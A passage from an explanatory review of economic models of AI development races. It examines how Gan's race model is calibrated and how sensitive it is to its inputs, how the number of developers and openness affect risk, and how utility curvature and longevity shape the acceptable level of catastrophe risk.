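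Dave and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap comes from how they set up the model. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do. A provider's published score is also set to its highest so far, to reflect how companies report results. If measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, a provider that never improved would have a published score about 3 points above its true level after ten rounds of testing. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for others to test.

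Dave and colleagues run the model in two ways. In the first, all agents follow fixed rules, which takes little enough computation to repeat many times. In the second, a language model generates the decisions of the providers, funders and regulator, along with reasons for them, while consumers still follow rules. There are fewer of these runs, so they use them mainly to examine the reasoning and to check the direction of the results.

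*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 firms, with a language model deciding for each whether to buy AI services from one of four vendors and whether to insure against losses. To estimate those losses, Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent carry out tens of thousands of office tasks, such as cleaning up files, and recorded its failures. After 300 simulated days, 84 percent of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75 percent when it was not. Insurance also reduced the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33.

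These averages come from three pairs of runs, with totals of 4 and 13 bankruptcies. Yuan and colleagues also hold moral hazard constant, meaning that insured firms do not become more careless, so the simulation cannot test one of the main objections to insurance. Some of their checks confirm only that the program works as intended. For example, one test finds that firms consider three vendors at a time, which is the number the program shows them.

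Other proposed simulations have yet to produce results. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* proposes testing policies in combination to find out which strengthen or undermine each other. In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues propose a policy sandbox with up to 100,000 agents based on interviews with real people. That could improve the representation of workers and consumers, but the decisions of frontier laboratories drive the race, and there are only a few of them to interview.

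## Putting numbers into a race model

A race model needs a figure for how dangerous a month of AI development is before it can produce dates and probabilities. A modeller might learn from interviews how firms and consumers behave, but not how large that danger is. Gan's model of competing laboratories is a good example of where such figures come from, because the paper labels its inputs and recalculates the results with different ones.

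The model covers a takeoff period in which capability, F, rises from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field).

### From computing power to catastrophe

A laboratory's computing power K doubles every six months, whatever the laboratory does with it:

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(t/6),

where t is the time in months. If the laboratory devotes a share x of this to research on more capable systems, F rises at the rate

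φ(F) · √(xK).

The factor φ(F) increases tenfold over the takeoff period, because better AI speeds up AI research. The square root means that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts

T = 12 · log₂(1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)) months.

A research share of 50 percent gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25 percent adds only about four months, because a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. At full speed, a laboratory covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months.

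Safety knowledge S grows by 0.086 a month as long as the laboratory devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] · e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of keeping a system of capability F in use, and it accumulates over time. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system, and it accumulates as capability increases, however slowly. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

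The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.39. The model assumes that there is no hazard after the takeoff period.

Slowing down lets a laboratory reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also leaves it exposed to the systems in use for more months. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. In the calibrated model, if safety research achieved nothing, V would be negative and nobody would slow down.

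### The racing condition

The laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth Π. A laboratory that finishes at time T wins it with probability

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories).

Here κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much the market rewards an early finish. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. A laboratory also has a value B that it keeps whether or not it wins the prize. Its expected payoff is

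e^(−H̄) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B),

where H̄ is the average cumulative hazard of all the laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs.

The main case has three laboratories, with Π = 3B, r = 0.25 percent and κ = 0.075. If all three are level and one finishes slightly earlier, it gains 0.25 percent of its payoff for each month saved because it receives the payoff sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth another 2.5 percent of its payoff. The total gain is 2.75 percent per month saved.

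A laboratory that finishes a month earlier adds V to its own cumulative hazard, but only V/3 to the average in its payoff. The race is in equilibrium when V/3 equals 2.75 percent, so V must be 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

The same steps work for any number of laboratories N. If π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the gain from a better chance of winning is κ(N − 1)π/N. Setting cost equal to gain gives

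V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying by N gives the racing condition

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083 or more.

Under a common rule, all laboratories slow down together, so none loses ground. The rule also accounts for the whole hazard, so delay is worthwhile as long as V is above r, or 0.25 percent a month. Racing laboratories need 33 times as much safety to justify a month's delay.

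### Where the inputs come from

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces stated targets, which may be data or judgments. The table below lists the main inputs. "Borrowed" means the number is someone else's judgment, and "fitted" means Gan chose the value that makes the model reproduce a target.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Borrowed |
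| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Borrowed |
| Probability of catastrophe with a legal cap on risk | 40% | Borrowed |
| Number of laboratories | 3 | Borrowed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Shares for capability research, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
| Gain in research speed from better AI | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Hazard that falls in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Assumed |
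| Hazard that comes from systems in use | Half | Assumed |
| Discount rate r | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Prize's share of industry value π | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Scale of research productivity | 0.017 | Fitted to the 18 months |
| Scale of the hazard | 0.38 | Fitted to the 75% |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

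None of these inputs was measured, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares a few of them with measured figures. Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which matches the assumed growth rate, though Anthropic is a fast-growing case. At most 27 to 38 percent of that spending went to serving paying customers, compared with 45 percent in the model. Safety accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026, compared with about 9 percent in the model if research computing includes both safety and capability work. The assumed shares are therefore not far-fetched, but the comparison covers only one company and, for safety, a single week.

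The inputs that describe danger have no such counterparts. Gan (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

### Tracing the 18 months and the 75 percent

The borrowed numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project. The post proposes several ways for the American government to slow AI development, which the group worked out in less than a week. One is to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and to require companies to stay below a legal limit.

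To illustrate such a limit, the group supposes that the assessors expect a takeoff period of 1.5 years and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that they conclude the limit could reduce this chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty".

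Gan also uses the 40 percent differently. The AI Futures Project applies it to a whole system of risk assessment, while Gan applies it to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Safety research continues during the pause, but computing power stays constant. To reach 40 percent, cumulative hazard has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51. The pause itself adds about 0.02, so a year of safety research has to cut the remaining hazard to 36 percent of its original level, which gives the model's figure of 0.086 a month.

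Gan calls this reading a modelling assumption, and it is questionable. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff period, when AI systems could help with safety work. It also expects a limit on risk to encourage safer designs, closer monitoring and the withdrawal of systems that misbehave. If these measures account for part of the drop from 75 to 40 percent, the fit wrongly attributes that part to an early year of ordinary safety research. The figure of 0.086 would then be too high, and delay would be worth less than the model implies.

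### What the research share can identify

The 50 percent research share is also an input. Gan assumes that racing laboratories choose it, then asks how strong the contest must be to make it an equilibrium. At that share V is 8.25 percent a month, and rearranging the racing condition gives

κπ = (V − Nr) / (N − 1) = (8.25 − 0.75) / 2 = 3.75 percent a month.

The target determines only the product of κ and π. Gan sets π at 0.5, which makes κ 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If π were 0.25, κ would be 0.15 and the same head start would multiply the odds by 6. If π were 0.75, it would multiply them by 1.8. All three versions produce the same race, so even a perfect measurement of how fast laboratories race could not show whether the prize is modest and nearly always goes to the first to finish, or huge and often goes to a later one.

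If one laboratory slows down slightly on its own, its rivals also slow down if Π is more than 3B, but speed up if Π is less than 3B. In the main case, Π equals 3B. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether slight restraint by one laboratory would encourage or discourage restraint in others without evidence about the size of the prize.

### Racing, coordination and the cases in between

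The table below gives the main results. A laboratory that "counts all its own hazard" acts as if it bore all of the danger from its own research, instead of one third.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each laboratory counts all its own hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
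| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row only repeats what was put into the model, while the other rows are results that depend on all the inputs above. The last row is probably the most relevant to a government worried about a foreign rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In this scenario, such a government could reduce the risk to 47 percent, but not to 6 percent.

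If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If every laboratory instead published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan also asks how much of the 69-point gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory already counts all its own hazard, the risk starts at 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of hazard reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard gives three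 times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance of winning.

### Refitting the model

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how far its outputs change. The 75 percent figure is an obvious input to vary, because other estimates are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These are not quite comparable with the model's figure, which should be higher because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

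The table below compares the main case with a version refitted to 25 percent.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, taking it away first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, taking it away after the hazard effect | 39% | 20% |
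| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

At 25 percent, the contest is no longer the larger of the two forces on average, so a policy that made the market less winner-take-all would slow the race less than in the main case.

The refit also changes what the model implies about the market. At 25 percent, κ falls from 0.075 to about 0.01, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5. How strongly customers reward an early product has no obvious connection to the chance of catastrophe. The model links the two because the strength of the contest is inferred from the danger laboratories accept. If they accept less danger, a weaker contest can explain their behaviour. Evidence on how much business AI companies gain from releasing early could test this inference, but Gan does not use any.

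Changing κ without refitting the other parameters changes the model's results sharply. If κ is halved, laboratories devote 8 percent of their computing power to research, the takeoff period lasts 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If κ is doubled, the research share reaches its maximum of 95 percent, the takeoff period lasts 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. Small errors in κ also matter, since a value of 0.082 would produce a research share of 75 percent and a value of 0.061 would produce 25 percent. The risk varies less over this range, from 66 to 79 percent.

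More productive safety research makes the laboratories race harder. If safety knowledge grew 25 percent faster, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would raise their research share to 61 percent, which would leave the risk at 66 percent. Raising the safety share has a similar effect. If every laboratory devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. The effect of adding laboratories depends on which of two ways Gan counts their combined hazard.

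### Where the fit breaks down

For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. This is because the two parts of V, the hazard that delay removes through greater safety knowledge and the hazard it adds through longer exposure, are closer in size when takeoff is shorter. At that share, a month of delay in an 18-month takeoff removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and adds 2.6. In a nine-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 points and adds 6.4, because the same total danger falls within half the time.

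In the nine-month case, the value of a month also peaks at a research share of 16 percent and then declines. If κ is chosen to satisfy the racing condition at 50 percent, that share would be the worst of the nearby choices rather than the best. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by either nearly stopping or racing as fast as it could.

Short takeoffs can still produce a race. If κ stays at 0.075 and the full-speed takeoff period is 9 or 12 months, the laboratories devote the maximum of 95 percent to research, and the risk is 77 to 79 percent. The assumption that they stop at 50 percent fails in these cases. For a 36-month takeoff period, the refitted model works and gives results close to the main case, with a risk of 4 percent and a duration of 84 months under the common rule.

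The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. At 10 percent, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percentage points, less than the 0.75 points that racing laboratories would demand even without a contest. They would therefore spend more than half their computing power on research whatever the value of κ.

These failures also occur with plausible inputs. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts from its own takeoff model range from 9 to 18 months. The 18-month example is therefore at the top of the range, and the fit fails in part of the range. The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent are also below the limit, although they are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

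### What the calibration achieves

The calibration requires all the assumptions to be consistent with each other. Someone who believes that a full-speed race carries a 75 percent risk, that safety research is as productive as the fit implies, and that laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research has to explain why the laboratories accept so much danger. Impatience and indifference to harm suffered by rivals explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 percent a month, so in this model the rest has to come from a strong contest. A payoff table alone would not have revealed this inconsistency, because it would not connect the speed of research to the amount of danger.

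In the model's main case, the risk is about 50 percentage points lower if all laboratories slow down than if only one does. This difference is far larger than the effect of rounding or small changes in the discount rate. Under the common rule, the risk is still between 4 and 10 percent for takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months.

But the model is not evidence that the real risk is 75 percent, since Gan chose the scale of the hazard to produce that figure. The 6 percent figure is an estimate only if the inputs are estimates too, and Gan acknowledges that the calibration "uses illustrative targets rather than identified causal estimates." Gan also lists as limits that the model fixes research shares and safety effort and gives laboratories no income from customers during the race. Laboratories that could see each other's lead and respond to it might race at a different speed. Gan adds that the numerical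 checks confirm the reported equilibria but do not prove that there are no others.

Two other assumptions limit what the model can show about the common rule. Computing power keeps growing regardless of what the laboratories do, and safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. Over 69 months, computing power would grow about 2,900-fold, even though the laboratories would use almost none of it to improve their systems. A company in that position would probably buy fewer chips, which would make the takeoff period even longer.

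Safety knowledge would meanwhile reduce the hazard about 380-fold, since e^(0.086 × 69) is roughly 380. This assumes that a rate fitted to a single hypothetical year holds for almost six years, that returns don't diminish, and that the knowledge stays relevant as AI systems change. If safety researchers ran out of good ideas after two or three years, a long delay would add exposure without much more protection, and the 6 percent would be too low.

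## How assumptions decide the recommendation

Lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe in Gan's model changes which of the two forces behind the race is larger, and so which one a government should tackle first. Sensitivity analysis is good at finding such influential numbers. It is much worse at revealing the effect of structural assumptions, such as what developers know about each other. These structural assumptions explain most of the disagreements between race models. Some inputs are also value judgments, which measurement cannot settle.

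### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input, leaves the rest at their baseline values and records the new output. The baseline here is RAND's two-country game with the earlier numbers, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 12 and c = 10, which make it a prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows what happens when each input in turn becomes 10 percent more favourable to caution.

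| Change | g | c | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 − x falls from 0.2 to 0.18 | 10.8 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A − B falls from 60 to 54 | 10.8 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c rises from 10 to 11 | 12 | 11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All of these | 9.7 | 11 | Coordination game |

An analyst who changed only one input at a time would report that the result holds when an input is off by 10 percent, but several such errors together overturn it. This method misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with the baseline at its centre. Every point the method can reach lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25 percent of the cube.

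Gan uses this method to test how much of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule disappears if the contest is removed first. The share is 91 percent in the main case and ranges from 69 to 96 percent as each input changes. With five laboratories, for example, it is 83 percent. The low of 69 percent occurs when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. At lower full-speed risks the share falls further, to 58 percent at a risk of 20 percent and 35 percent at a risk of 15 percent.

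After each change to an input, Gan refits the productivity of safety research, the scale of the hazard and the strength of the contest. This keeps the model matched to its targets but can hide the input's effect. For example, changing the assumed share of computing power for safety alters none of the results, because the refitted productivity of safety research offsets the change. Without refitting, a higher safety share does lower the risk. A flat line in a sensitivity chart may therefore result from refitting, even when the input is important.

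### Changing all inputs together

Global sensitivity analysis draws all the inputs at random from stated ranges, runs the model for each draw and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a standard way to measure this. The first-order index of an input X for an output Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the first-order index of an input X, the modeller fixes X at one value and averages the output Y over the other inputs, then repeats this for other values of X. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share of the variance that X explains alone. The total index also includes the share that X causes in combination with other inputs. One-at-a-time analysis misses these combined effects.

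In the two-country game, let Y = g − c be the net gain from accelerating against a cautious rival. The inputs x, A − B and c are independent and uniformly distributed, with x between 0 and 0.5, A − B between 0 and 100, and c between 0 and 10. The table below shows where the variance in Y comes from, and how this changes if c ranges from 0 to 100 instead.

| Source of variance | c from 0 to 10 | c from 0 to 100 |
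|---|---|---|
| x alone | 40% | 5% |
| A − B alone | 40% | 5% |
| x and A − B in combination | 13% | 2% |
| c | 6% | 87% |

For the same game, an adviser using the narrow range would tell the government to study how much haste helps and how valuable it is to come first, while an adviser using the wide range would tell it to study the danger.

Sobol indices also measure variation in a numerical output, and that variation may have little effect on the recommendation. If the net gain moves between 20 and 40, the variance is large but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The standard calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger rise together. A common scheme also needs about 12,000 runs for ten inputs and a base sample of 1,000, and analysts must repeat each run of an agent-based model with different random numbers. That would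 be very expensive if a language model made the agents' decisions.

An input can have a sensitivity index of zero because of how the model is built. In Tan's comparison between launching first and letting a rival launch, the loss from disaster cancels out, so that loss has an index of zero whatever range the modeller gives it. Sampling within the model cannot show what would happen if the rival were willing to wait.

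### What a share of simulated cases measures

Random draws also let a modeller report the share of simulated cases with a particular result. In the two-country game, a draw is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than g. With the ranges above, g can be written as 50uv, where u and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose c ranges from 0 to 10. If g is above 10, the draw is always a prisoner's dilemma. This happens with probability

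P(uv > 0.2) = 1 − 0.2(1 − ln 0.2) = 0.478.

In the other 52.2 percent of draws, g averages 4.04, so c is smaller than g 40.4 percent of the time. The share of prisoner's dilemmas is therefore

0.478 + 0.522 × 0.404 = 0.689,

or about 69 percent.

Now let c range from 0 to 100. Since g never exceeds 50, the chance that c is smaller than g is g/100. The average of g is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, so 12.5 percent of cases are prisoner's dilemmas. By changing the range of c, a modeller could report either that most cases are prisoner's dilemmas or that seven in eight are coordination games, with no new evidence about AI.

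The share also depends on how values are spread within the range. If c runs from 0.1 to 100 and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold interval, the share is 61 percent. This distribution and the uniform one are both common ways to represent ignorance about a quantity.

Changing a model's structure can introduce outcomes that no choice of parameter ranges would produce. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it instead adds a loss d, drawn from 0 to 10 like c, 61 percent of the draws are prisoner's dilemmas, 8 percent are coordination games, and 8 percent are games of chicken. In the remaining 23 percent, each country holds back whatever the other does. In RAND's form of the model, 31 percent of the draws would have been coordination games, in which an agreement might be needed, but with d added, most of those draws need no agreement.

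The share of simulated cases that produce an outcome is a probability only if the input ranges and distributions express what someone believes about those inputs. Otherwise, the share reflects the modeller's choice of ranges and distributions.

### Mapping the thresholds

A modeller can avoid assigning probabilities by finding the values at which the result changes. In RAND's game, it changes where c equals g. A government that is unsure of c can then ask how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the advice.

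Fudenberg and Koh draw such a map for their two firms. With α = 0.25, β = 0.15 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the boundaries depend on g, the speed of safety progress.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Permanent pacing is impossible below | Permanent racing is impossible above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% a year | 15% a year |
| 0.6 | 4% a year | 10% a year |
| 0.8 | 2% a year | 5% a year |

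At a hazard of 5.5 percent a year, the firms cannot keep pacing if g, the rate of progress in safety research, is 0.4, and they cannot keep racing if it is 0.8. At 0.6 they could do either, so an agreement would be most useful there. So a government that knew the hazard exactly would still need to know g.

The map does not show which row describes the real world. It also holds α and β fixed, and no one could draw a map that varied every input. Its boundaries depend on the form of the model, so they could move or disappear if, for example, firms could pay for faster safety progress.

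### Whether more developers raise the risk

A government that reviews a merger between AI companies, or considers funding a new company, needs to know how the number of developers affects the danger. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda says that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes." *Racing to the precipice* gives a case where the opposite is true. If each team knows only its own capability, with enmity e = 0.5 and capability range µ = 5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

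In this case, a team takes full precautions if its capability is high enough. The cut-off is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so competition makes more teams willing to take risks. But the most capable team wins, and it falls below the cut-off only if every team does. The chance of this is 0.3² = 9 percent with two teams and 0.6⁵ = 7.8 percent with five. When it happens, the winner's average risk is one in three with two teams and one in six with five, because the best of five teams is usually close to the cut-off. Multiplying the chance by the average risk gives the 3.0 and 1.3 percent.

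The result reverses if µ is below about 3.8, since cutting corners then helps weak teams more. At µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. It also reverses at µ = 5 if the teams know each other's capabilities. The runner-up is then more likely to be close behind, and the risk rises from 10 to 22 percent.

In the Oxford model, extra teams can be useful because each new team draws its own capability, which may be higher than anyone else's. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave out this effect, so a new firm in their model only divides the same resources further. The models therefore differ on whether a new developer might be more capable and, as a result, more careful than the existing ones.

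In Gan's model, every laboratory has its own computing power, and the result depends on how their hazards add up. Gan first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. As laboratories are added, each one takes into account a smaller part of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. The share of computing power used for research rises from 11 percent with two laboratories to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four, and the risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent.

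Gan also considers a fixed hazard for each laboratory. In this case, a laboratory takes the same fraction of its own hazard into account however many rivals it has, but its share of the prize shrinks as others enter. Under Gan's formula, the safety gain it needs to accept another month of delay is 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Because this threshold falls beyond three laboratories, each one slows down slightly as more enter. Total risk still increases in all the cases Gan calculates, because there are more sources of danger.

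This assumption would matter to a regulator choosing between a merger and a limit on speed. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, extra laboratories do harm mainly by making everyone hurry, and a speed limit could remove most of that harm. But if every advanced system is dangerous, extra laboratories add risk even at a safe speed.

Competition can also make firms delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. An advantage from moving first can lead them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, so fewer firms enter than would maximise their joint profits. Race models in which firms cannot learn from each other's deployments cannot produce this delay.

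### What openness reveals

The models also give conflicting results on openness. In the Oxford model, risk is at its lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, openness helps firms keep pacing, and Gan finds that an ideal form of open source would end the race.

Whether knowing a rival's position makes a developer more or less willing to take risks depends on what developers can do afterwards in the model. In the Oxford model, teams choose their precautions once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can cut precautions to catch up, and its rivals cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot cut precautions, but they can see whether a rival is speeding up and speed up in return, which makes cheating less attractive.

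Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, how long firms hide new capabilities matters only when the hazard is between the two thresholds described earlier. All firms racing also remains a Nash equilibrium for every delay studied, so faster disclosure can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee that firms will choose it.

Gan uses "open source" to mean that every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. The laboratories then share one frontier, so extra research by one brings the finish closer for all without improving its own chance of winning the prize. The research also raises their shared hazard in the same proportion as it saves time. Each laboratory therefore balances danger against delay as a common rule would, so they slow to the same pace.

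Publication might destroy much of the prize, but in Gan's model this would not change the pace, and it might not even leave the laboratories worse off than in the race. If B is the value a laboratory keeps without the prize, Gan's payoff formula gives each laboratory 0.48B in the race and about 1.6B under open source. Even if publication destroyed the whole prize, each would get 0.79B. However, a laboratory could gain by keeping its own findings private while the others published theirs.

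Gan acknowledges that real releases come after a delay and that foreign rivals could use them too. The model also treats the danger as laboratories losing control. If published findings helped others build weapons, openness could increase the danger even while slowing the race.

A policy of "transparency" could mean publishing firms' test scores or having outsiders monitor their work. Publishing scores lets rivals see who is ahead, as in the Oxford model, while outside monitoring can show whether a firm is keeping to an agreed pace. An inspector who reported only breaches of that pace would give firms much of the information they need to keep restraining themselves, without telling a trailing firm exactly how far behind it is.

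### How much a richer future is worth

A model that recommends a pace for AI development also has to compare the benefits of AI with the loss of human lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress if it brings faster economic growth but could cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which economists often measure with a parameter γ and which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

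At γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Jones finds that if AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, the gains in consumption could justify accepting a risk of extinction of up to about 33 percent. At γ = 2 or more, with the same growth, the highest acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, that extinction is worth 0, and that a 1 percent rise in consumption initially adds 0.01. If AI multiplies consumption by K, a year of life is worth

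6 + ln K for γ = 1, and 6 + (1 − K^(1−γ))/(γ − 1) for a higher γ.

Developing AI is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 6/(the new value).

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| More than any limit | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth adds only 1 unit to the original 6, and a tenfold increase provides 0.9 of that unit. When utility is bounded like this, Jones can extend the cautious result to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosively fast. Log utility has no such ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. The acceptable risks in the table are higher than 2 percent partly because consumption in this example would stay constant without AI. If ordinary growth will make people richer anyway, AI has less to add.

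Economists can estimate γ from the financial risks people take with their own money. A government also needs to decide whether to apply the same value to a risk it imposes on everyone, including people who would have refused it.

### Longer lives and later generations

AI might also extend lives, which can make a much larger risk seem acceptable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, these people will die anyway.

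If people have M years left on average and would have L years after a safe launch, an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − M/L. If M is 40 and L is 1,400, the limit is 97 percent, as in the paper's simplest model. That figure is not a recommendation, because the model leaves out who gains and who loses, and counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first.

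Discounting lowers the limit. If each year of life is worth 1 percent less than the year before, the limit in this example falls from 97 to 67 percent. It falls to 30 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to 14 percent at a rate of 5 percent. But if life after a safe launch were twice as good, the limit at the 3 percent rate would rise from 30 to 65 percent.

Bostrom's fuller models include both factors, along with safety progress and a diminishing value of extra years. In these models, high probabilities of catastrophe are still often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best timeline further, presumably because old and ill people have the least time to wait. For many parameter values, the best plan is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause makes most sense if safety research progresses fastest once there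 is a nearly finished system to study.

Counting future generations can reverse the recommendation. Suppose that a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 percent, and that 8 percent of the people now alive would die during it. Without the delay, a person alive today has an 80 percent chance of benefiting from a safe launch. With it, the chance is 0.92 × 0.85, or 78 percent, so the delay is slightly worse for people now alive. But it raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 85 percent, which matters far more if billions of people not yet born also count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of future generations to future work and acknowledges that including them would affect which timeline is best overall.

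Race models involve the same choice about whose losses to include. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and in the earlier example both firms prefer racing to pacing if the hazard is below 4 percent a year. Suppose that a disaster also costs outsiders 50 times what a firm is earning per year at the time. Racing is then worth

(1 − 50h) / (r + h − (α − β)),

where h is the hazard and r the discount rate. With r = 0.12 and α − β = 0.10, this equals the value of pacing when h is 1 percent. A government that counted outsiders fully would therefore want the firms to slow down at any hazard above 1 percent. If it counted only half of these losses, perhaps because many of the victims would be foreigners, the threshold would be 1.6 percent.

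## Comparing the models with observed behaviour

Observation can show whether people in a race behave as a model predicts, but whose losses the model should count is a value judgment. There is little evidence so far on how people behave: researchers have run simulations, role-playing exercises and one experiment in which paid participants played an idealised AI race. A few decisions by AI companies in 2026 offer weaker evidence.

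### People in an idealised race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a version of the evolutionary race game. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the choices in the game.

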